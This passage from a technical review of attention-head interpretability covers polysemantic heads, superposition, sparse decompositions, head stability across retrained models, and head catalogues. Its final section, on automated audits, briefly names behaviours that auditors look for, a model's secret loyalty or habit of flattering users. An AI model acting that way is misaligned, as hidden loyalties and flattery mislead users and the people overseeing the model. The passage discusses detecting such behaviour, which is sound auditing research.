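The third head attends mostly between places, along with some names of people and teams. Luger and colleagues couldn't tell from ordinary text what linked them. One clue was that the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Perhaps the head avoided attending between things that belonged together.

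HeadVis tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a named country, when only four of them were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head ignored where the cities were, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The effect is also visible in the head's queries and keys. The researchers compared the vectors for countries and cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights transformed the vectors, the similarity was −0.47 for a country and its own cities and 0.01 for a country and foreign cities.

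This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the head's behaviour on ordinary text fits it much less well. Some passages that activate the head have nothing to do with places. In others, it attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The researchers conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does, even with places.

A passage about a trip to Zambia shows why token patterns can mislead. The suppression head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at "a". The suppression head was responding to those features, which can't be seen from the word itself.

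Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the idea that the head avoids matching places. But with 51 other African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so a mismatch with Zambia can't explain all of the original attention.

### Several jobs in one head, or one job in several heads

Polysemanticity is different from attention superposition, in which a model spreads one job over several heads, often because it has more jobs than heads. The two can occur together, but Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

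They argue this by comparing heads with neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron's output is a single number multiplied by a fixed direction. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, its output alone doesn't show which one is present, so the model must use other neurons to separate the two. A head writes in as many as 64 or 128 independent directions, depending on its size. It can use one direction for years and another for line breaks, and later layers can separate the two without using other heads. The researchers don't know whether the line-width head works this way or also shares its jobs with other heads.

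Most clear examples of attention superposition come from toy models, and the first of these later came into doubt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) trained small models on skip-trigrams, such as "0 ... 1 → 4" and "0 ... 2 → 5". A head that attends to the 0 writes the same thing whether the current token is 1 or 2, so it can't predict 4 in one case and 5 in the other. The models spread each rule over at least two heads.

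Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how two heads can handle many such rules:

1. The first head always attends to the current token and predicts as if a 0 had appeared. After a 1, it predicts 4.
2. If there is no 0, the second head also attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite, which cancels the prediction.
3. If there is a 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing, so the prediction stands.

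The researchers were no longer sure that this counted as superposition. The example is still a good warning for anyone labelling heads, because someone who studied only the first head would conclude that it always predicts 4 after 1.

Another toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), fit five artificial attention jobs into two heads. Luger and colleagues think such toy models may not capture what happens in real models. They suspect that superposition occurs in real language models but say they have no confirmed example. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear in a few heads viewed together.

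The heads that help Haiku break lines share a job but don't meet this standard. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of them gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, while the combined output of several heads separates the two cases. Each head can still be understood on its own as measuring some distances better than others.

### Smaller units than heads

Several groups have tried to replace heads with smaller units that each do one thing. The simplest method uses the kind of sparse autoencoder behind the 2024 survey of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) show that the autoencoder's features can reveal more than head labels do. For example, the features suggested that the position information supplied by induction heads in the indirect-object circuit is whether the repeated name came before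 or after "and".

The researchers checked this without the autoencoder. They built sentences with different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". When they patched in the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from these sentences, 93% of the logit difference remained, relative to zeroing the outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

But the features are often narrower than a head's job. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next word, such as "board". The autoencoder also takes only the heads' outputs as input, so it can't be used to explain why the heads attended where they did.

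Multi-token transcoders keep track of where information comes from. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained them on an 18-layer model. Each unit detects something at an earlier token, moves it to the current token and writes it there. To move it, the unit uses its own mixture of the attention patterns of the model's heads:

$$A_{\text{unit}} = \sum_h w_h A_h$$

A unit can represent a job that several heads share, because its attention is a weighted sum of theirs. For example, a unit might have weights of 0.6 on one head and 0.4 on another. If those heads give a token 0.5 and 1.0 of their attention, respectively, the unit gives that token 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.7.

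When Jermyn and colleagues allowed each unit to use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy, and its units looked harder to interpret. They took this as evidence of superposition, and reported "significant evidence" for it overall. Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, ask for more specific evidence. Limiting each unit to one head would also make the transcoder perform worse if several understandable heads shared a job, as the line-breaking heads do, so the comparison doesn't show that any job is hidden from someone studying one head at a time.

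Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learns new attention patterns instead of mixing existing ones. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at each token. Each small head writes in a single direction, and groups of 64 share one QK circuit.

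In Llama-3.1-8B, this produced units that work together on arithmetic. For "36 + 62 =", one unit responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The Lorsa units also include narrower versions of known types, such as separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and the word "you".

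He and colleagues estimated how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. About half of the units needed two or more, though their main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at only about 25%. But these figures don't establish superposition in the stricter sense either. The unit for "you", for instance, draws about equally on two heads, both recognisable induction heads.

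All three methods can in principle separate the line-width head's jobs, because the head writes the output of each job in a different direction. But they split up a single job that needs many directions, because each learned unit writes in only one. An induction head, for example, can copy almost any word, so the methods have to divide copying among many units. Luger and colleagues argue that induction and succession may be easier to understand as single behaviours. If the answer-selection head does only one job, the methods would probably split that job in the same way.

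The QK side is even harder. He et al. found that Lorsa became much less accurate when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads. Jermyn et al. tried to build attention scores from simple pairs of query and key features, but couldn't match the model's patterns with a reasonable number of active pairs. Nearly all of the contribution came from about 1,000 induction features.

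Luger and colleagues propose testing these methods on simple heads first. For the line-width head, a researcher would look for three separate heads that each do one of its jobs and together reproduce its output. This would test more directly whether the head is polysemantic than looking at clusters on a plot.

### What a catalogue could list

If heads aren't reliable units, a catalogue could list jobs and, for each model, the heads that perform them. Based on the HeadVis study, some entries for Haiku might look like this:

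| Job | Attends from | Attends to | Head | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure line width | A line break | The previous line break | Line-width | Needs help from heads that count characters |
| Join a split year | The last three digits | The "1" before them | Line-width | Only 1000 to 1986 |
| Join a split word | A later piece | An earlier piece | Line-width | Not measured |
| Repeat relevant content | A point where such content comes next | Content marked as relevant | Answer-selection | Description too loose to test |
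| Avoid places from the same set | A place | Places outside its set | Same-set suppression | Covers only part of what the head does |

A row can list several heads, and the same head can appear in several rows. The last column matters because a head generally has other roles besides the one it plays on a given prompt, as Kamath and colleagues say of their own labels.

The learned units are not ready to serve as taxonomy entries themselves. Each layer has thousands of them, and He and colleagues found that most of Lorsa's were inactive. The methods also usually cover one layer at a time. When Jermyn and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers, it needed only about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, so some units may be parts of something that spans layers.

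Groups of units might be more useful. Jermyn and colleagues found that induction units often used almost the same mixture of heads, and so formed clusters that looked more like a single job. But cluster sizes varied smoothly, with no natural boundary between narrow and broad jobs, so someone would still have to decide how finely to divide them.

The largest public resource is still organized by head, not by job. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, had added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Users can rank a model's heads by scores such as the induction score, read the passages behind the scores and download the data. Neuronpedia computed everything on the same collection of text, which removes one reason for scores to differ between models. Each page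 is identified by layer and head number, and users must work out for themselves how many jobs the head does.

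## Whether the same heads appear in retrained, larger or differently built models

Neuronpedia's HeadVis pages cover 37 models, but what someone learns about a head in one model helps with another only if the second model has something similar. A head type recurs if some heads in the second model pass the same test, whatever else they do, whereas a particular head recurs if the second model has a counterpart that behaves like it in general.

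One model might have a head that does induction and also joins years split across tokens, while another model does these jobs in two separate heads. Both models would have induction heads, but no single head in the second would match the first model's head.

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in four model families, and Elhelo and Geva found heads for many of the same relations in six models. Both results are about types of head, and neither group compared retrained copies of a single model.

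### Fifty refits of the same design

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. For 24 of the configurations, they varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model had feed-forward blocks, and the training algorithm. They trained each of these 24 configurations 50 times with different seeds, on 2 billion tokens. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

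The researchers compared heads by their attention patterns. Two models with different seeds store information in different internal directions, but the rows and columns of an attention pattern always stand for the same tokens, so patterns from different models line up without any adjustment. To score a head, they chose one model as the anchor and followed four steps:

1. Run the anchor and another refit on the same prompt. Flatten the two heads' attention patterns into lists of numbers and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if the heads never attend to the same token.
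2. Average this similarity over all the prompts.
3. Repeat the comparison for every head in the same layer of the other refit, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other refits.

For a head $h$ in anchor $m$, with $N$ refits and a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, the stability score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_g(p)\big)$$

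where $g$ runs over the heads in the same layer of refit $n$.

Here is the calculation for two invented one-layer models, P and Q, with two heads each. P1 attends to the previous token and P2 to the first token. Q1 attends to the previous token and Q2 to the current one. At the first token, all four have to attend to that token, because there is nothing before it. When heads put all their attention on a single token, the cosine similarity is just the share of positions at which both choose the same one:

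| Pair of heads | 4-token prompt | 10-token prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and Q1 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P1 and Q2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.175 |
| P2 and Q1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.35 |
| P2 and Q2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.175 |

P1's best match is Q1, with a score of 1.00. P2's best match is also Q1, with a score of 0.35. With only two models, step 4 has nothing to average. If P1's best match in a third model scored 0.90, P1's stability would be (1.00 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.95.

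### The dip in the middle layers

In the configuration with eight layers, eight heads per layer and feed-forward blocks, trained with Adam, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the last. The other deep configurations had a similar dip. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way up.

A head might score poorly because its counterpart is in a different layer. Bali and colleagues tested this by allowing matches from any layer. The scores rose slightly, as expected with more candidates, but the dip remained. The best matches for heads in the middle layers were also spread across a wider range of neighbouring layers than those for heads near the top or bottom.

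The gap between a model's most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. It was smaller in models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights a little at every step. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward blocks and in all the attention-only models, but made little difference in shallower models with feed-forward blocks. AdamW hardly changed how well the models predicted text, so two models can perform about equally well and still differ in how likely their heads are to reappear when the model is retrained.

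The researchers tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations. Eight of these configurations are weak evidence because they have only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. In the models with 8 or 12 layers, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.84.

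Stability also fell sharply as prompts got longer. The researchers cut 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words, with each shorter version forming the opening of the longer ones. They suggest that longer prompts allow more interactions between tokens. Some of the fall is arithmetic, though, because all heads match at the first token, which is a fifth of a 5-token prompt but only 2% of a 50-token prompt. In the invented example, P2 and Q1 do different things, but their similarity is 0.50 on four tokens and 0.20 on ten.

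Bali and colleagues also claim that the most critical heads may be the hardest to replicate. They zeroed each head in an anchor model, measured how much worse the model predicted the prompts, and then correlated this damage with the head's stability within each layer. The correlations tended to become more negative in deeper layers, which would mean that unstable heads matter more there. But the researchers call the correlations small and somewhat noisy. In a layer with eight heads, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Zeroing one head at a time can also understate a head's importance, because other heads compensate for it. The correlations are a reason to study unstable heads further, but they do not establish that the important heads are the unstable ones.

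### What the stability score counts as a match

The score does not account for what heads write, so a Name Mover in one retrained model would match well with a Negative Name Mover in another, despite their opposite effects. The researchers used heads' outputs to make a separate map of all their configurations, in which heads from similar relative depths were close together. This supports comparing layers by relative depth but does not identify which heads do the same job.

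Attention sinks can raise the score too. If two heads each give 80% of their attention to the first token and the other 20% to different tokens, their cosine similarity is roughly

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

By default, the software that Bali and colleagues used puts a start marker at the beginning of each prompt, which gives heads an obvious place for spare attention. The score doesn't correct for this, so two heads that put most of their attention on the marker would look almost identical even if they attended differently to every other token. The marker is probably the token that matters least.

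Several heads can also match the same partner. In the invented example, P1 and P2 both match Q1, and neither matches Q2. The average for P's layer is 0.68, but if Q is the anchor, the average is 0.59, because Q2's best score is 0.175. Pairing each head with a different partner would also give 0.59. This problem is worst in layers where many heads look alike, because any of them can serve as a match.

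When Bali and colleagues compared heads within the same layer of the same model, heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive, while those in the early and late layers resembled one another more. They treat this as a second finding that mirrors the first, that middle-layer heads match less well across refits. It could also partly explain the first, since a distinctive head is harder to match by luck. A useful baseline would be how well each head matches the other heads in its own model. If a head scores 0.95 across refits and 0.94 against its neighbours, the 0.95 is little evidence that this particular head recurs.

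The main test used 100 prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, which ChatGPT wrote to cover many styles. The prompts are too short to show what a retrieval head does in a long document. Heads that respond to rare inputs may be inactive on most of the prompts, so two heads could match because both are inactive.

Finally, Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that write to it, but they measured the two differently. For the residual stream, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same prompts as similar to each other. Rotating a model's internal directions doesn't change the CKA score, so two models can store information quite differently and still score highly. The heads' score, a cosine similarity, is high only when heads attend to the same tokens. A CKA of 0.9 therefore can't be compared directly with a cosine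 similarity of 0.7, and measuring the heads' outputs with CKA as well would have made a fairer comparison. If the residual stream is in fact more stable, auditors could study it instead of the heads.

These problems cast more doubt on the size of the dip than on its existence. Most of them push scores up, so the high scores in early layers are harder to interpret than the lower scores in the middle. An average of 0.70 in a middle layer is fairly good evidence that some heads there lack a close counterpart in other refits. The researchers did not label any heads, so we can't tell from this average whether the layer's head types are missing too.

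### Consistent in time but not in place

Trott tested one type, the previous-token head, across retrained models. The study used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, nine seeds of each size, and text from ten English stories. At 16 points in training, Trott recorded the highest previous-token score of any head in each model. This score rose so consistently at around 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, that one curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models.

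The correlation between training curves averaged 0.99 for two models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so these figures mostly confirm that the timing is consistent.

Larger models reached a higher peak, and their scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply. The peak may be higher partly because they have more heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, and the highest of 384 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 24, even if the heads are otherwise similar.

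The strongest head's layer was less predictable. It was split between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia-14M, and across model sizes it only loosely tended to be in the middle. When Trott instead measured attention to the previous token divided by attention to the current one, the findings about timing still held, but those about layer did not.

Tracking the highest score among all heads at each training step is a good way to find out when a head type appears. It can't show whether a particular head keeps the role, because a different head could become the top scorer without visibly changing the curve.

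Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found that heads that help determine which sense of a word is meant also develop at a similar time across seeds, but not always in the same layer. "Lamb", for example, means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how much each head attended from the ambiguous noun to the word that settled its meaning. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention rose most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

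These are the same models, the same two layers and almost the same timing as for previous-token heads. The two studies may have found many of the same heads, because the helpful word in the test sentences always comes immediately before the noun. When Rivière and Trott put words such as "kind of" in between, one of the two main heads in the standard Pythia-14M kept attending to the helpful word, but the other switched to whatever came just before the noun. They did not repeat this check on the nine seeds. The seed results are therefore good evidence for a head that attends to a preceding modifier, but weaker evidence for a "word-sense head".

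The label fits Pythia-410M better. Some of its heads attended to the helpful word both when other words intervened and when it was a verb instead of an adjective. But removing six of the best candidates had a very small effect, and none on the layer that represented word senses best. In Pythia-14M, the effect of removing heads was about 30 times as large. The smaller model evidently depends more on heads with a narrower function.

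A third experiment with random seeds used a task that the researcher built into the training data. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on short stories, some of which included a "secret code" that the model later had to recall. All six models learned the task, but each used different heads. In one model, zeroing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while zeroing four other heads in that layer had no effect.

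The type thus recurred in all six models, supported by at least one clear causal test. But "different heads" means heads with different addresses. Since the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, two retrained models could use heads that behave identically and still have no address in common. Deciding whether a particular head recurred would require matching heads by behaviour, as Bali and colleagues did.

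### The same algorithm with different heads

Within a single training run, a head stays at the same layer and position, so researchers can follow it directly. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at up to 154 points in training. They looked for the components behind four tasks, including the indirect-object task studied in GPT-2 small, and scored how closely the heads among them matched four known types.

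Each type appeared at a similar point in training whatever the model's size. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and Name Movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. The models learned the tasks that use each type at about the time it appeared.

Heads did not always keep those roles. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, L5H9, lost that behaviour late in training, just as L11H0 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant.

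To test whether the indirect-object circuit's method changed along with its heads, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step contributed. They removed the influence of one class of heads on the next, then divided the effect by the effect of removing everything that could influence the same step. For example, if removing all the earlier components lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and removing the S-Inhibition heads alone lowers it by 1.2, those heads account for 60% of the effect. The figures were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They stayed stable later in training and were also high in larger Pythia models.

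This goes further than most evidence about recurring types, because it tests how the heads relate to one another and how they affect the answer. It covers only one task in detail, and the models were all trained on the same data, each only once. The calculation starts only after every class of head has appeared, so it cannot detect whether a model solved the task differently before then.

The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, while those in larger models did. Copy-suppression heads, which work against the right name in GPT-2 small, help in Pythia. Both names already have high scores by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the wrong one because it appears more often. In both models the heads suppress a word that earlier layers already predict, so a catalogue entry copied from GPT-2 small could keep that description but would have to omit the claim that they work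 against the right answer.

The number of components in a circuit also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. A list of classes may carry over from a small model to a larger one, but the number of heads in each class probably won't.

### How induction heads change during training

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models through training, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B saw 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B about 3 trillion and OLMoE about 5 trillion. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 parts of a feed-forward block. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the token after the previous copy of the current token at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were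 spread evenly. The threshold for a sink was 30 times the even share.

| Model | Three induction heads by | Half of all heads are sinks by | Overlap between first and final induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 20 billion (earliest version available) | 419 billion | 0.29 |

Induction heads and sink heads appeared in all three models, with induction heads appearing well before most of the sinks. None of the models ever had a sink head in its first two layers. However, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two consecutive checkpoints in OLMo, while it climbed gradually in the other two models. Xu attributes the contrast between Pythia and OLMo to their training data, but OLMo also has twice as many heads per layer and a somewhat different design.

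The timing also affects how concerning sinks are for the stability score. Bali and colleagues trained their models on only 2 or 9 billion tokens, so the models may have had few sinks. Sinks would be a much greater concern when applying the score to a fully trained model, which has them in most of its heads.

The last column of the table is the Jaccard overlap between the first heads to pass the induction test and those that pass it at the end. Models with similar overlaps changed in different ways. OLMo started with one induction head, kept it and gained two, so its overlap is 1/3. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads dropped from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less, while another head rose from 25 times to 165. With so few heads, adding or removing one changes the overlap a great deal.

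Xu then tested whether the heads that had lost their label still mattered. The three in Pythia had become sinks. Zeroing them early in training had lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points, but by the end it made no difference. In OLMoE, one former induction head, L6H1, had become a duplicate-token head, and zeroing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Zeroing L3H15, which had always detected duplicates and had never been an induction head, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

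Xu concludes that detecting duplicates is one step of induction, and that a test for induction heads misses the heads that perform this step. This account differs from the usual one, in which an earlier head attends to the previous token. It resembles the second method that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The experiment did not trace what L3H15 sends to later heads, so it doesn't show whether OLMoE works this way.

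The test was also very hard for these models. It used random tokens with a single earlier example to copy, and at the end of training Pythia 1B was right 4% of the time, OLMo 1% and OLMoE 5%. A loss of 3 points is therefore most of OLMoE's accuracy. The results may not describe induction on ordinary text, where the models do far better. The same caution applies to the finding in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that a small group of induction heads is necessary in every model tested, including these three.

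### One attention template in 17 models

A shared attention pattern is even weaker evidence when no one has shown what the heads do with it. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of words in patterns such as AAABAAA and asked for the next item. They started with the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs most resembled human brain recordings from the same task. Two groups stood out: "repetition" heads, which attended to the items that repeat, and "novelty" heads, which attended to the odd one out.

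The researchers averaged the attention of each group to make a template, a grid of 56 numbers with one for each of the seven visible positions in each of eight kinds of sequence. They applied the two templates unchanged to every head in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. A head matched a template if its own grid had a correlation of at least 0.50 with it.

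On average, 46.7% of heads matched the novelty template and 17.5% matched the repetition template. A type that includes nearly half of a model's heads does little to distinguish them. Scores on the two templates also had a correlation of −0.83 across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, so the two types look more like opposite ends of one scale than separate kinds.

As a check, Pinier and colleagues clustered the 20 most brain-like heads in each model without using the templates. The three largest clusters included a novelty-like one in all 17 models and a repetition-like one in 13. About 44% of those heads matched the novelty template, which makes the first result less surprising. The 17 models are also not independent, because many are base and tuned versions of the same model, and Wu and colleagues had found that such versions have much the same retrieval heads.

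The patterns recurred, but removing repetition heads reduced accuracy more than removing novelty heads. When the researchers removed heads in order of their match to the repetition template, accuracy fell by up to 11.2 percentage points more than when they removed random heads. Removing novelty heads did less harm than removing random ones over most of the range. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads usually lowered it to below 50%.

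How they built the grids may help explain this. They rescaled each head's attention so that the weights on the seven items added up to one. A head that puts 99% of its attention on a sink and the last 1% on the odd one out can therefore match the template as well as a head that puts all its attention on the odd one out. The random heads were also distributed differently across layers, so part of the gap may be due to depth. Even so, a novelty match in one of these models is not enough to infer that the head was important for the task.

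### Which kind of recurrence each study supports

The studies give much better support for recurring types than for recurring heads:

| Source | What differed | Does the type recur? | Does a particular head recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues | Seed | Not tested, as heads had no labels | Often in early and late layers, less often in the middle |
| Trott | Seed and size | Yes, judged by attention alone | Not tested; the strongest head's layer varies |
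| Rivière and Trott | Seed | Yes for attention to a preceding modifier | Not tested; the strongest head is in one of two layers |
| Xu, six small models | Seed | Yes | Unknown, since only addresses differ |
| Tigges and colleagues | Training time and size | Yes, with similar causal roles in one task | Some heads lose their role to others during training |
| Xu, three larger models | Training time, data and design | Yes | Some induction heads last and others don't |
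| Pinier and colleagues | Size, family and tuning | The pattern does, but it need not matter for the task | Not tested |

Part of this difference comes from the tests. A type counts as recurring if any head in the model passes, and a larger model has more heads that could pass. For a particular head to recur, a single head in the other model must match it across all the prompts, so a model that divides the same jobs differently among its heads will fail. Looking for the match at the same position doesn't help, since the correlation between matched positions in Llama and Mistral was near zero.

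An experiment that combined the two approaches would give a clearer answer. Researchers would retrain one model many times, find the heads in each copy that pass a causal test for the same type, and compare those heads on ordinary text. If the heads also matched closely there, a description of one could stand in for the others. If they matched only on the causal test, researchers could safely reuse the label but not the rest of the description.

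## Whether head labels can support automated audits

If labels carry over between models, an auditor could run a set of detectors on a new model and get a list of what its heads do. This would require researchers to agree on a set of types. The closest existing sets come from a survey that collects types from other papers and a study that sorts the heads of six models by cognitive function.

### Two candidates for a common catalogue

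Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, collect about 40 named types and sort them into four stages, which they base on an analogy with human problem-solving:

| Stage | What its heads do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | Bring in facts learned in training | Memory heads |
| In-context identification | Pick out relevant parts of the prompt | Previous-token, duplicate-token and retrieval heads |
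| Latent reasoning | Combine the information | Induction and successor heads |
| Expression preparation | Turn the result into an answer | Amplification heads, which strengthen the chosen letter in a multiple-choice question |

A type qualifies for the survey if someone has described it in a model that reads from left to right. There is no common test. Retrieval heads have to attend to the token they copy, while truthfulness heads qualify because a classifier can use their activity to separate true answers from false ones. For "negative heads", which favour "no" in yes-or-no questions, the test is a formula based on the attention from each token $i$ to the words "Yes" and "No" in the prompt:

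$$\sum_i \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\,\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

A token that gives 0.4 of its attention to "No" and 0.1 to "Yes" adds 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, to the score. This kind of score can't be compared with a retrieval score or a classifier's accuracy, so the catalogue has no single standard for how well a head fits its type.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their stages may overlap and that researchers have rarely tested whether a head type found in one model family does the same thing in another. Some of their survey's entries also differ from the original findings. The survey describes Negative Name Movers as preventing names from reaching the end of the sentence, but in GPT-2 small these heads attend to the name and lower its score. Its account of the indirect-object task also includes subject, relation and amplification heads,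 which are not among the original circuit's seven classes.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, apply one procedure to every head. They chose eight functions in advance: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. They then assigned heads to these functions in five steps:

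1. Take 750 questions from reasoning benchmarks and have GPT-4o split each into simpler subquestions, with one function label per subquestion. After human checks, 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions remained.
2. Have the model answer each subquestion, and average every head's output over the five most important tokens of the answer.
3. Train a classifier to predict the function from these outputs.
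4. Score each head by how much its output contributes to the classifier's prediction of each function.
5. Rank the heads for each function and keep those before the elbow of the curve.

For function $c$ and head output $x_j$, the importance score in step 4 is

$$I_j^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial x_j}\cdot x_j\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_c$ is the classifier's score for that function. The criterion is therefore that a head's output helps to identify the kind of question. A head could meet it without doing the work, for example if its output merely differs between numbers and names. "Retrieval" heads in this sense need not be the ones that pass the needle test.

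The number of heads assigned to a function also depends on the cut-off. In Llama-3.1-8B, 3.42% of heads, or about 35, scored above a fixed importance threshold for inference, the smallest share of any function. The elbow rule selected 139 heads for inference and 59 for mathematical calculation.

The stronger evidence comes from masking. Ma and colleagues suppressed the heads for one function, or the same number of random heads, and counted how many answers stayed close to the originals. In most cases the chosen heads did far more damage, but there were exceptions:

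| Model and function | Answers unaffected, random heads masked | Answers unaffected, chosen heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 84.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, decision-making | 90.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematical calculation | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, logical reasoning | 20.3% | 21.9% |
| Yi-1.5-6B, knowledge recall | 38.4% | 41.4% |

Some of these tests were probably small. The decision-making percentages are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests about 22 questions.

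Heads labeled for one function can also matter for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads left 33.3% of knowledge-recall answers unaffected, fewer than the 38.4% left after masking the knowledge-recall heads. The labels were more specific in Qwen3-8B, where masking retrieval heads harmed knowledge recall no more than masking random heads did. Ma and colleagues list their assumption that each head has one function as a limitation.

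### What an audit would need from the labels

An audit has to cover the parts of the model where a problem could arise. Zheng and colleagues note that most known types belong to the middle two of their four stages, so there are fewer types to look for in the first and last. Auditors look for behaviours such as a secret loyalty or a habit of flattering users, and none of the eight functions in *Cognitive Mirrors* would obviously reveal either. A behaviour could also depend mainly on the feed-forward blocks, which head labels don't cover.

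Auditors also need to know how often a detector is wrong. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and 47 of them are retrieval heads, the number that one detector found in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose also that a new detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it finds 90% of the retrieval heads, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it rejects 95% of the others. It would flag about 42 of the 47 retrieval heads and 49 of the 977 other heads, so only 46% of the heads it flags would be retrieval heads.

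The result depends heavily on the specificity and on how rare the type is:

| True members | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 95% | 42.3 | 48.9 | 46% |
| 47 | 99% | 42.3 | 9.8 | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 4.5 | 51.0 | 8% |

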